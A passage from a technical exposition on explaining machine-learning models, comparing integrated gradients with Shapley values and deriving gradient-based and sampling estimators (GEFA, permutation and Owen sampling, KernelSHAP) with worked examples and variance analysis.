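2. Move the first group from baseline to explicand along a straight line while the other features stay fixed, and give each feature in the group its IG score for that move.
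3. Do the same for each remaining group in turn.
4. Average the scores over all orders.

With $m=1$, every group has one feature, whose score is its marginal contribution, so the result is baseline Shapley. With $m=d$, all the features move together and the result is IG. The running example with $m=2$ gives (2, 16/9, 20/9). Features 2 and 3 share a group in one third of the orders, so these scores are one third of the way from the Shapley values to IG.

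This calculation suggests that a few groups are enough to approximate the Shapley value. If features interact only in pairs, the result is a weighted average of IG and the Shapley value, where the weight on IG is the probability that two given features share a group. With eight equal groups, that probability is less than 1/8 for any number of features.

Schut and colleagues tested the approximation on 40 Fashion-MNIST images. They measured error as the squared difference from a sampled estimate of baseline Shapley, scaled so that identical maps score 0 and a map of all zeros scores 1. With eight or more groups and 10,000 random orders, the error was very close to zero. With one group, which is IG, it was always above 1.1, so IG was further from the Shapley estimate than a map of all zeros. The agreement between IG and Shapley values on multilinear functions therefore can't be used to predict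 how they compare on an image classifier.

The method is also much faster than sampling baseline Shapley directly. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with each colour value of each pixel as a feature, one random order took 696 seconds for baseline Shapley and 0.23 seconds for the method with eight groups. But the speed comes from computing exact gradients, which requires white-box access.

Schut and colleagues then compared the maps in a deletion test, where a lower area under the curve is better. With the same all-zero baseline for attribution and deletion, the eight-group method scored 0.057 on Fashion-MNIST, against 0.216 for IG. On ImageNet, with the ResNet it scored 0.014 against IG's 0.060, and with a vision transformer 0.023 against 0.118. The test favours Shapley-like methods because deleting pixels one at a time produces the same kind of mixed images baseline Shapley uses.

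The result also depends heavily on the baseline. On the ResNet, IG did better when the scores were computed with a black baseline but pixels were deleted by turning them white (0.080 against 0.183), and also when the colours were reversed (0.089 against 0.172).

### Averaging over baselines

A single baseline is often arbitrary. Schut and colleagues found that five baselines for a photograph of a toucan gave visibly different maps, although the network assigned each baseline a toucan probability below 0.5%. A common remedy is expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues (2021), which averages IG scores over randomly drawn baselines:

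$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb E_{x'}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')\bigr].$$

Averaging the scores over several baselines changes their total from $f(x)-f(x')$ to $f(x)-\mathbb E[f(x')]$, where $\mathbb E[f(x')]$ is the average output over the baselines. A feature that matches one baseline can still receive credit from comparisons with the others.

The marginal Shapley value is the average of baseline Shapley values. Expected gradients generally differs from it for the same reason that IG differs from baseline Shapley, because averaging doesn't change how IG divides interactions for each baseline. Suppose the baseline in the running example is (0, 0, 0) half the time and (1, 1, 1) the other half. The second baseline equals the explicand and contributes nothing, so expected gradients gives (1, 2/3, 4/3), while the marginal Shapley values are (1, 1, 1). The two agree for every set of baselines only if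 $f$ is the sum of a multilinear and an additive function.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that Shapley values averaged over baselines keep linearity and the dummy property, but treat interchangeable features alike only if the distribution of baselines is symmetric in those features. For instance, let $f=x_1+x_2$, with both features equal to 2 in the explicand. If each feature's baseline value is either 2 or 1, and is 2 with probability $p$ for the first feature and $q$ for the second, their scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$. These differ when $p\neq q$, although the features are interchangeable in the model. Neither score is wrong, because a value of 2 is more unusual for one feature than for the other.

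The gradient method gives the Shapley value when applied to $F$. If $v(S)$ already averages over baselines, then $F$ does too, and by Owen's theorem, integrating its gradient along the diagonal gives exactly the marginal Shapley values.

### Axioms that separate IG from the Shapley value

The axioms most often cited in favour of IG or baseline Shapley don't help to choose between them. Schut and colleagues prove that both methods, and all those between them in the paper's family, satisfy the same eight axioms, including completeness, linearity, the dummy property, symmetry and invariance to linear changes of unit.

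Other single-path methods besides IG also treat interchangeable features alike, contrary to the original IG paper's claim that IG is the only one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* cites counterexamples whose paths follow the straight line when two features have matching values and deviate from it otherwise. The same paper proves that IG is the only such method among those whose paths never reverse a feature's direction, if the method must also be unaffected by linear changes of unit.

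Proportionality favours IG. It requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be proportional to the features' values. Suppose two investors put 5 and 1 units of money into a fund whose return is the cube of the total. IG divides the return of 216 into 180 and 36, so every unit earns 36. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, so the large investor earns 34 per unit and the small one 46, even though the units are identical. This is a strong argument for IG when the features are costs or investments in a common unit. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and few models depend only on the sum of features such as income, age and years in a job.

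The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, but IG does not. This axiom requires that if raising a feature can never lower the output, then raising it in the explicand must not lower its score. IG violates this for $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0). At the explicand (0.9, 1), the first feature is the smaller one all along the path and gets the full 0.9. At (5, 1), the second feature is the smaller one, and the first gets zero. Raising the first feature therefore lowers its score from 0.9 to 0, even though the output rises. The Shapley value gives each feature 0.45 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

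Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function and mistakenly report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 at (5, 1). Both values should be 0.5, because either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0 and the two together raise it to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi are right that IG's answer is also intuitive, since it gives all the credit to the feature that limits the output. This is useful for finding out what currently limits the output, but confusing for an applicant who has just increased their income and sees income's score drop to zero.

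Another axiom, ordinality, requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is rescaled by any increasing function, such as replacing income with its logarithm, and the model is adjusted to match. Schut and colleagues note that economists proved that the cost-sharing method behind baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom. Baseline Shapley itself satisfies it by definition, because it uses only two values of each feature, and the adjusted model gives the same outputs when those values are rescaled. IG violates the axiom, as the running example showed when $x_3^2$ replaced $x_3$.

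No method can satisfy all of these requirements. Sundararajan and Najmi consider methods that satisfy linearity, the dummy property, symmetry and invariance to linear changes of unit. They show that baseline Shapley is the only such method that also satisfies demand monotonicity, and that IG is the only one that also satisfies proportionality. Their proofs rely on cost-sharing results, and critics have questioned whether those results carry over to machine learning. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since given rigorous proofs for IG that cover many common networks. According to Schut and colleagues, the question is still open for some of the axioms that single out baseline Shapley.

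The better choice depends on the features. IG is more convincing when intermediate values are meaningful and the features share a natural scale, such as doses of one drug or sums of money. In a table that mixes incomes, ages and categories, the scales are partly arbitrary, so ordinality is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value. Words have no intermediate values, so a query-only explainer can't apply IG to them directly, but it can integrate the gradient of $F$.

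## Estimating Shapley values from gradients in the proxy space

An explainer can estimate the gradient of the multilinear extension $F$ using only queries to the model. It draws masks at random, queries the model on each, and differentiates the probabilities of the masks instead of the model. Averaging these estimates along the diagonal gives the Shapley values, and every query updates the scores of all features. The simplest version of this estimator has infinite variance, but changing the weights makes the variance finite without extra queries.

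### GEFA

Cai and colleagues presented GEFA (gradient-estimation-based explanation for all) at ICML in July 2025. Like GEEX, it is a path method that uses estimated gradients, but it works in the proxy space and so accepts any type of input. Its scores are unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, so each score's expected value equals the true Shapley value for any number of queries.

This result, which Cai and colleagues call surprising, follows from Owen's theorem that the average gradient of $F$ along the diagonal is the Shapley value. An unbiased estimate of that gradient at a random point on the diagonal is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value. Researchers usually treat path methods and Shapley methods separately. Sarpong and Commey, for example, put them in different families, but GEFA belongs to both. Freie Universität Berlin's announcement of Cai's doctoral defence,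 *Proxy Gradient Estimation for Black-Box Feature Attribution* (2026), describes the estimator as a bridge between them.

Cai and colleagues report that GEFA produces better explanations than traditional sampling-based estimators of the Shapley value in quantitative evaluations across various settings. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025), their evaluation uses normalised AOPC. This deletion score depends only on the order of the features, so a higher value doesn't show that GEFA's attributions are closer to the true Shapley values.

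The rest of this section derives an estimator from the definitions of $F$ and the Shapley value. The estimator has the properties that Cai and colleagues describe, but GEFA's sampling scheme may differ in its details.

### The basic estimator

Suppose the explainer keeps feature $i$ with probability $p_i$. The mask entry $z_i$ is then 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 with probability $1-p_i$, and the derivative of its log-probability is

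$$\frac{\partial\log P(z\mid p)}{\partial p_i}=\frac{z_i-p_i}{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

This equals $1/p_i$ if the feature is on and $-1/(1-p_i)$ if it is off. On the diagonal every probability equals $t$, so the basic estimator works as follows:

1. Draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each feature independently with probability $t$, and query the model on the resulting mask $z$.
3. For every feature $i$, compute $v(z)\,\dfrac{z_i-t}{t(1-t)}$, where $v(z)$ is the model's answer.
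4. Repeat, and average the results for each feature.

To prove that the estimator is unbiased, fix $t$ and let $S$ be the set of kept features other than $i$. Feature $i$ joins $S$ with probability $t$, in which case step 3 gives $v(S\cup\{i\})/t$. Otherwise it gives $-v(S)/(1-t)$. The expected result is

$$t\cdot\frac{v(S\cup\{i\})}{t}-(1-t)\cdot\frac{v(S)}{1-t}=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S),$$

which is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to $S$. Averaging over $S$ gives the slope of $F$ at $(t,\dots,t)$, and averaging over $t$ gives the Shapley value.

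Each query returns only one of the two outputs whose difference is a marginal contribution, so the estimator never computes a marginal contribution. The subtraction happens when it averages over queries, counting outputs positively if the query includes feature $i$ and negatively if it doesn't.

Unlike finite differences, this method doesn't divide by a small step, so rounding the outputs adds little error. If every output is off by at most 0.005, every marginal contribution is off by at most 0.01, and so is the expected score.

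Other explanation methods also differentiate sampling probabilities. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) trains a separate explainer to produce attributions quickly. It uses policy gradients, which is the reinforcement learning name for score-function estimates. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* changes features gradually instead of switching them on or off. Each feature takes values from the training data, and the path gradually shifts the weight towards values near the explicand's. Only the weights change along the path, so the gradient again requires only model outputs. Because a feature can pass through intermediate values, the scores generally differ from Shapley values.

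### Why the variance is infinite

The weight on an output can be very large. If $t=0.001$ and feature $i$ happens to be on, its weight is 1,000. Such draws are rare, but not rare enough to keep the variance finite. For a fixed $t$, the average squared weight is

$$t\cdot\frac1{t^2}+(1-t)\cdot\frac1{(1-t)^2}=\frac1t+\frac1{1-t},$$

and the integral of this from 0 to 1 is infinite.

When $t$ is near 0 and feature $i$ is on, the other features are almost certainly off, so the large weight multiplies $v(\{i\})$. Near $t=1$, the large negative weight multiplies $v(N\setminus\{i\})$, the output with only feature $i$ removed. The variance is finite only if both outputs are exactly zero, which will hardly ever be true of a real model. In the running example, $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{1,3\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ all equal 2, so all three scores have infinite variance.

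For any one feature, about one query in 10,000 has a weight above 100 in absolute value. A run of 1,000 queries therefore has about a 10% chance of including such a weight for feature 1. That query's mask is almost certainly {1} or {2, 3}, and the query alone shifts the estimated score, whose true value is 2, by 0.2 or more.

The average still converges to the Shapley value, and only slightly more slowly than an average with finite variance. In practice, though, the error bars are unreliable, because a run without an extreme draw looks more precise than it is. Restricting $t$ to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 would cap the weights at 100, but it would also bias the estimate by leaving out both ends of the path.

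### Averaging out the switching probability

The explainer uses $t$ to draw a mask, but the model's output depends only on the mask. Many values of $t$ can produce the same mask, and each would give it a different weight. Averaging the weight over those values removes this source of randomness. This step, called Rao-Blackwellization, never increases the variance.

Suppose the mask keeps a coalition $S$ of size $s$. Its probability for a given $t$ is $t^s(1-t)^{d-s}$, so for a feature in $S$ the average weight is

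$$\frac{\int_0^1 t^{s-1}(1-t)^{d-s}\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^{s}(1-t)^{d-s}\,dt}=\frac{(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!}{s!\,(d-s)!/(d+1)!}=\frac{d+1}{s}.$$

The same calculation gives $-(d+1)/(d-s)$ for a feature outside $S$. The largest possible weight is now $d+1$, so the variance is finite.

The explainer no longer needs to draw $t$. It can draw a coalition size uniformly from 0 to $d$ and then a random coalition of that size, because every size is equally likely. If the features switch on at random times, as in the proof of Owen's theorem, then $t$ is one of $d+1$ independent uniform numbers and is equally likely to have any rank among them.

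The weights also follow from Shapley's formula without any mention of gradients. Collecting all the terms that contain a particular output $v(S)$ gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(d-s)!}{d!}\,v(S)-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\,v(S).$$

Dividing each coefficient by the probability of drawing $S$, which is $s!\,(d-s)!/(d+1)!$, gives the same two weights. The sampling scheme comes from the gradient path, but the estimator is an ordinary weighted sample of the terms in the Shapley value.

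In the running example, suppose the explainer draws the mask $(1,0,1)$. The model returns 2. Here $d=3$ and $s=2$, so features 1 and 3 have weight $4/2=2$ and feature 2 has weight $-4/1=-4$. The query contributes $(4,-8,4)$ to the three running averages. With only eight masks, all the possible contributions fit in a table:

| Coalition | Probability | $v(S)$ | Weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
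| none | 1/4 | 0 | (−4/3, −4/3, −4/3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| {1} | 1/12 | 2 | (4, −2, −2) | (8, −4, −4) |
| {2} | 1/12 | 0 | (−2, 4, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| {3} | 1/12 | 0 | (−2, −2, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |
| {1, 2} | 1/12 | 2 | (2, 2, −4) | (4, 4, −8) |
| {1, 3} | 1/12 | 2 | (2, −4, 2) | (4, −8, 4) |
| {2, 3} | 1/12 | 4 | (−4, 2, 2) | (−16, 8, 8) |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1/4 | 6 | (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) | (8, 8, 8) |

The probability-weighted average is (2, 2, 2), which is correct. No single contribution is close to it, and some have the wrong sign.

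### Making the scores add up exactly

For any number of features $d$, the weights sum to zero in every row of the table except the first and last. For a coalition of size $s$, each of the $s$ features in the coalition has weight $(d+1)/s$ and each of the $d-s$ features outside it has weight $-(d+1)/(d-s)$, so the two groups contribute $d+1$ and $-(d+1)$. A partly filled mask can therefore move credit between features without changing the total.

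The total depends only on the empty and full masks. If the explainer draws them at random along with the rest, the total is wrong whenever they come up too often or too seldom. Querying each of them once and giving them their exact probabilities removes this error. Together they contribute $(v(N)-v(\emptyset))/d$ to every feature. The explainer then draws sizes only from 1 to $d-1$, which changes the factor $d+1$ in the weights to $d-1$:

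$$a_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n v(S_k)\,w_i(S_k),\qquad w_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{d-1}{|S|}&i\in S\\[2mm]-\dfrac{d-1}{d-|S|}&i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

The scores now add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ after any number of queries, even one. With a fixed baseline this is $f(x)-f(x')$, so completeness holds exactly and therefore can't be used to check accuracy here. In the running example, the query of $(1,0,1)$ adds $(2,-4,2)$ to the equal shares $(2,2,2)$. If the explainer stopped there, it would report $(4,-2,4)$, which adds up to 6 but is badly wrong.

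The formula also gives the Shapley value a simple reading. Let $A_s$ be the average output over coalitions of size $s$ that contain feature $i$, and $B_s$ the average over coalitions of the same size that don't. Then

$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\frac1d\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}(A_s-B_s).$$

Each feature's score starts as an equal share of the total. It rises if coalitions that include the feature tend to have higher outputs than coalitions of the same size without it. In the running example, feature 1 starts with a score of 2. Among single-feature coalitions, the average output is 2 with feature 1 and 0 without it, a difference of 2. Among pairs, it is 2 with feature 1 and 4 without it, a difference of −2. The differences cancel, so the score remains 2.

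### Reducing the variance with control variates

Most of the remaining variance comes from the overall level of the outputs, which is unrelated to any particular feature. If a classifier's output stays near 0.9 for every mask, the estimator multiplies 0.9 by large positive and negative weights that cancel only on average.

As with Gaussian noise, subtracting a constant from every output can lower this variance without changing the expected score, because each feature's weights average to zero. The constant should be close to the typical output, since a poor choice can increase the variance.

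The weights average to zero even among coalitions of a single size, so the explainer can use a different constant for each size. This is useful when the output rises steadily as more features are present. In the running example, the average output is 2/3 for single features and 8/3 for pairs. The variance of a single query's contribution changes as follows:

| Version | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 |
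|---|---|---|
| Random $t$ in the weights | infinite | infinite |
| $t$ averaged out | 41.3 | 25.3 |
| End masks computed exactly | 14.7 | 6.7 |
| Average for each size subtracted | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In practice, the explainer has to estimate the average for each size. If it uses the same queries for the averages and the scores, each output influences the average subtracted from it, which creates a small bias. The explainer can avoid this by computing the average for each query from the other queries.

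A control variate can also vary with the mask. The explainer chooses a simple function $g(S)$ whose Shapley values are known, applies the estimator to $v-g$, and adds the Shapley values of $g$ back. By linearity, the result stays unbiased if $g$ is fixed before the queries, and the closer $g$ is to $v$, the less remains to estimate. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) apply control variates to Shapley estimates for any machine-learning model and find large reductions in variance on several datasets with many features, with almost no extra computation.

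Querying masks in complementary pairs removes a constant without having to choose one. If $S$ contains feature $i$, its complement $N\setminus S$ does not, and the formula gives $w_i(N\setminus S)=-w_i(S)$. The average contribution of the pair is therefore

$$\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2}\,w_i(S).$$

Pairing each coalition with its complement is the counterpart of mirrored Gaussian noise. Any part of $v$ that is the same for both cancels exactly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Shapley value depends only on the other part, the odd component of $v$, which changes sign between a coalition and its complement. The cancelled part would therefore only add noise to the estimate.

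In the running example, a pair's average contribution has a variance of 2 for every feature. Two independent queries with the end masks computed exactly would give variances of 7.3 for feature 1 and 3.3 for the others. Subtracting the average for each size lowers these to 1.3 and 0.7. Pairing is therefore safer when the explainer knows nothing about typical outputs, but subtracting good constants can reduce the variance further. For a purely additive model, pairing cancels little beyond a constant, and the second query adds no information.

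### How the error depends on the number of features

For coalitions of size $s$, the average squared weight is $(d-1)^2/(s(d-s))$. Averaging over all sizes gives

$$\frac{2(d-1)}{d}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}\right),$$

which is about 10.3 for 100 features and 19.6 for 10,000. The variance per query therefore grows only with the logarithm of $d$ if the outputs stay within a fixed range. This looks like a great improvement on a gradient estimate whose variance grows in proportion to $d$, but the scores themselves usually shrink as $d$ grows.

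The sampling error is easy to calculate for a model that returns only 0 or 1. After subtracting ½, every output is ½ or −½, so its square is always ¼. With 100 features, the standard error of each score after $n$ queries is about $1.6/\sqrt n$, or 0.016 after 10,000 queries. If the output rises by 1 between baseline and explicand, the average score is 0.01, which is smaller than that error. The estimate can pick out a few dominant features, but reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average score would take about 2.6 million queries.

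Drawing very small and very large coalitions more often reduces the error somewhat, because they have the largest weights. If the explainer draws size $s$ with probability $q_s$, the weights become $1/(s\,q_s)$ for features in the coalition and $-1/((d-s)\,q_s)$ for the others. Making $q_s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$ keeps the average squared weight below $\pi^2$, or about 9.9, for any number of features. This halves the variance for 10,000 features but reduces it by only about a fifth for 100.

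Unbiasedness alone is a weak reason to choose an estimator, because an estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one run. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) derives an unbiased version of KernelSHAP and compares it with the original. In the experiments, the original had negligible additional bias and significantly lower variance, so it was the better one to use.

### Saturation and cancellation

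Cai, Ardoin and colleagues found in their paper on retraining that ordinary integrated gradients did barely better than random scores on a Swin Transformer, an image classifier. They suggest that the output may be flat along most of the path, so that evenly spaced gradients miss the part where it changes, or that the effects of different features may cancel out.

Sampling in the proxy space handles the first problem well. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if at least one of 100 patches is visible and 0 otherwise. The slope of $F$ on the diagonal is $(1-t)^{99}$, so nearly all the change happens before $t=0.05$. A grid of 20 midpoints along the diagonal would give each patch a score of about 0.004 instead of 0.01. The sampling estimator uses no grid and is right on average, but without a control variate its standard error after 1,000 queries is 0.1, ten times the true score. Subtracting 1 from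 the outputs makes every partly filled mask contribute zero. The two end masks then give each patch its correct score of 0.01.

Cancellation is harder to avoid. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$ with baseline (0, 0) and explicand (1, 1), integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues propose averaging over several paths that deviate from the straight line, but this can't help here if the set of paths is symmetric in the two features. The output is 0 at both endpoints, so the scores must sum to zero, and by symmetry each must be zero.

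The Shapley values are also zero, because each feature adds 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second. An estimator of the Shapley value therefore converges to zero too. To check whether a zero score comes from effects that cancel, an explainer can query two more masks per feature, one that adds the feature to the baseline and one that removes it from the explicand. In this example, the feature's effects in those two cases are 1 and −1.

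### Do marginal contributions waste information?

Cai and colleagues argue that traditional estimators may waste information by computing marginal contributions, and that GEFA gives better explanations because it avoids this. Each marginal contribution uses two outputs and provides information about only one feature, even though every output $v(S)$ appears in the formula for every feature's Shapley value.

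In the running example, the query of {1, 3} returns 2, and estimators differ in how many features they use it for. An estimator that samples one marginal contribution at a time might compare it with {1}, which also returns 2, and record a contribution of 0 for feature 3, without using the query for features 1 and 2. An estimator that switches on the features in the order 1, 3, 2 uses the query twice, first to record 0 for feature 3 and then $6-2=4$ for feature 2. The gradient estimator uses it for all three features at once.

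With 50 features and a budget of 5,000 queries, the first approach yields 2,500 marginal contributions, or 50 per feature. The second approach yields about 98 per feature, because each complete order takes 51 queries and yields one marginal contribution per feature. The gradient estimator updates each feature's estimate nearly 5,000 times.

However, these updates are much noisier than marginal contributions. A marginal contribution is the difference between two outputs whose inputs differ in one feature, so the effects that the other features have on their own cancel. In the running example, feature 1 always adds 2, so a single marginal contribution gives its Shapley value exactly. The gradient estimator's contributions to the same score range from −16 to 8, even with $t$ averaged out. If the model ignores a feature, every marginal contribution for that feature is zero, but the gradient estimator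 gives zero only on average, so the feature can get a sizeable score when there are few queries.

Sample reuse has the clearest advantage when features interact strongly, because marginal contributions then vary widely and a few of them give a poor estimate of the average. For feature 2, the marginal contribution is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so an estimate from two queries has a variance of 4. A complementary pair of masks also takes two queries, but its estimate has a variance of 2 and it updates the other two features as well. For a nearly additive model, marginal contributions have the advantage, since one per feature is almost enough. A fair test therefore has to compare the two approaches' errors for the same number of queries, because the number of updates per query doesn't determine which is more accurate.

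## Sampling-based estimators of the Shapley value

The standard estimators of the Shapley value either average marginal contributions or fit a linear function to the model's outputs. They all work with query-only access and any value function. The query counts below are for a fixed baseline, where each $v(S)$ takes one query.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

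1. Put the $d$ features in a random order.
2. Query the baseline, then switch the features on one at a time in that order and query the model after each change.
3. Credit each feature with the change in the output when it was switched on.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

Evaluating one order of the features takes $d+1$ queries and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. All orders share the empty and full coalitions, so each further order takes $d-1$ new queries. The estimator is unbiased. It also satisfies completeness after a single order, because the marginal contributions within an order add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.

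After $n$ orders, the standard error of a feature's score is the standard deviation of its marginal contributions divided by $\sqrt n$. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge\epsilon\bigr)\le2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Sampling 2,952 orders is therefore enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% probability, which takes about 145,000 queries for 50 features. This bound allows for contributions that vary between −1 and 1. If their standard deviation is only 0.1, about 16 orders are enough.

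Mayer and Wüthrich prove in *Shapley Values* (2025) that if $v$ is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, every order used in permutation sampling gives each group its correct total. In the running example, where $F(p)=2p_1+4p_2p_3$ and the Shapley values are (2, 2, 2), the order 1, 2, 3 gives (2, 0, 4). Feature 1 has the correct score, and features 2 and 3 have the correct total, but the split between them is wrong.

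### Owen sampling

Owen sampling uses Owen's theorem, which expresses the Shapley value as an average slope along the diagonal of the cube of probabilities:

1. Choose a probability $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each feature independently with probability $t$, which gives a coalition $S$.
3. For every feature $i$, compute $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\setminus\{i\})$.
4. Average over many coalitions and many values of $t$.

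One of the two coalitions in step 3 is always $S$ itself, so $d+1$ queries again give one marginal contribution per feature. GEFA also samples masks but uses each output on its own, whereas Owen sampling makes $d$ further queries per mask to compute differences. These differences don't form a chain from the baseline to the explicand, so the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ only on average, and only if the values of $t$ represent the whole interval correctly.

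Okhrati and Lipani put $t$ on a grid $0,1/Q,\dots,1$ and draw $M$ coalitions at each point. The grid introduces a bias that more coalitions per point can't remove. For the earlier classifier that returns 1 if any of 100 patches is visible, the trapezium rule with $Q=20$ gives each patch about 0.025 instead of 0.01. Drawing $t$ uniformly at random removes the bias. Liu and colleagues also point to unbiased versions that divide the interval, or the range of coalition sizes, into parts and sample from each.

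Okhrati and Lipani's estimates converge to the Shapley values as $Q$ increases, even with one coalition at each grid point, because the errors at different grid points average out. They incorrectly write that $M$ must increase too. Their pseudocode also has two mistakes. It sums over $Q+1$ grid points but divides by $Q$, which inflates the scores of an additive model by 5% when $Q=20$. It also adds feature $j$'s value to the masked input even if the mask already includes that feature, which would double the value.

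Okhrati and Lipani tested the method on a small neural network that predicts credit-card default from 15 features, comparing the estimates with exact Shapley values for 50 customers. With 2,000 samples, the mean squared error was $0.56\times10^{-6}$ for permutation sampling and $0.32\times10^{-6}$ for Owen sampling. A version that also uses the complement of every coalition reached $0.12\times10^{-6}$.

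However, 2,000 coalitions at 16 queries each take 32,000 queries, almost as many as the 32,768 needed for exact computation, so sampling is unnecessary at the budget where the final errors were measured. A test on handwritten digits with 784 features and at most 200 samples is closer to practical use. Owen sampling's estimates fluctuated less there too, but the test had no exact values to compare them with.

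### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, fits a linear function to the model's answers. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

among all scores that add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. The weight $\mu(S)$ is largest for coalitions that contain very few features or nearly all of them. Fumagalli and colleagues trace this result to work by Charnes and others in 1988.

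To see why it holds, call the bracket the residual of $S$. At the minimum, the weighted sum of the residuals over all coalitions that contain a feature must be the same for every feature. Otherwise, moving a little credit from one feature to another would improve the fit. Subtracting the sum for feature $j$ from the sum for feature $i$ leaves only coalitions that contain exactly one of the two:

$$\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\mu(T\cup\{i\})\Bigl(v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})-(\phi_i-\phi_j)\Bigr)=0.$$

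A share $s(d-s)/(d(d-1))$ of the coalitions of size $s$ contains $i$ but not $j$. This cancels the factor $s(d-s)$ in the weights, so these coalitions have the same total weight, $1/d$, at every size. The difference $\phi_i-\phi_j$ is the average of $v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})$, with all sizes of $T$ counted equally. Shapley's formula gives the same difference. Since both sets of scores also have the same total, they are equal.

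The full sum has $2^d-2$ terms, so KernelSHAP uses a sample:

1. Query the empty and full coalitions.
2. Draw $n$ other coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$ and query each.
3. Find the scores that minimise the sum of squared residuals over the sample and have the correct total.

This takes $n+2$ queries. Each query result affects all the scores, and completeness holds exactly. If the model is additive, the scores are exact once the sampled coalitions determine a unique fit.

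Sampling generally makes the estimator biased. The least-squares solution multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector computed from the same coalitions, and the average of such a product usually isn't the product of the averages. Mayer and Wüthrich add that for any sample size, there is some chance that the fit has no unique solution, so the estimator's expected value isn't well defined. In the running example, a sample could contain only {1}, which would determine $\phi_1=2$ but not how features 2 and 3 share the remaining 4.

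The estimates still converge to the Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, for large samples, the errors are approximately normal with a variance proportional to $1/n$. In an example with four features, their formula predicted the standard deviation well with 256 or more coalitions, and the bias was negligible.

### Unbiased KernelSHAP and a stopping rule

The matrix that KernelSHAP inverts depends only on how the explainer draws coalitions, not on the model. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee compute its average exactly and estimate only the vector that contains the model's outputs. With $H=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{d-1}$, their unbiased estimator simplifies to

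$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{d}+\frac{2H}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n v(S_k)\Bigl(z_i^{(k)}-\frac{|S_k|}{d}\Bigr),$$

where $z^{(k)}$ is the mask of coalition $S_k$. This is the gradient estimator from the proxy space with the end masks computed exactly, except that it draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$ instead of drawing all sizes equally often. Regression and the gradient path therefore lead to the same family of unbiased estimators.

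Removing the bias means sampling many more coalitions. Covert and Lee found that, to reach the same mean squared error, the unbiased version needed 30 times as many coalitions as KernelSHAP on census data, 24 times on bank-marketing data, 36 times on gene-expression data and 1,269 times on credit data. The reason can be seen with an additive model, which KernelSHAP fits exactly. The unbiased version multiplies each output by a fixed weight, so its errors average out only over many coalitions.

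Covert and Lee also propose a rule for deciding when to stop. Sampling ends when the largest standard error is below a fraction $\tau$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and the lowest score:

$$\max_i\mathrm{SE}(\hat\phi_i)<\tau\,\bigl(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\bigr).$$

For the unbiased version, the standard errors can be computed directly from the spread of the individual contributions. For KernelSHAP, the explainer computes separate estimates from batches of $m$ coalitions and multiplies their variance by $m/n$.

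The same quantities can be used to forecast how many queries are needed. Suppose that after 1,000 queries the largest standard error is 0.04 and the scores range from −0.3 to 0.5, a spread of 0.8. The ratio of the error to the spread is 0.05, five times the target of 0.01. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, reaching the target takes about 25,000 queries in total. In Covert and Lee's tests, early forecasts were too high on average, but this bias shrank as the number of samples grew.

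The rule is less reliable for small scores than for large ones, since the estimate for a feature whose true score is below 1% of the gap can still have the wrong sign. The rule also fails when all the Shapley values are equal, as in the running example. Any gap between the estimated scores is then sampling error, so it shrinks at the same rate as the standard error and the ratio never reaches the target.

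### Pairing each coalition with its complement

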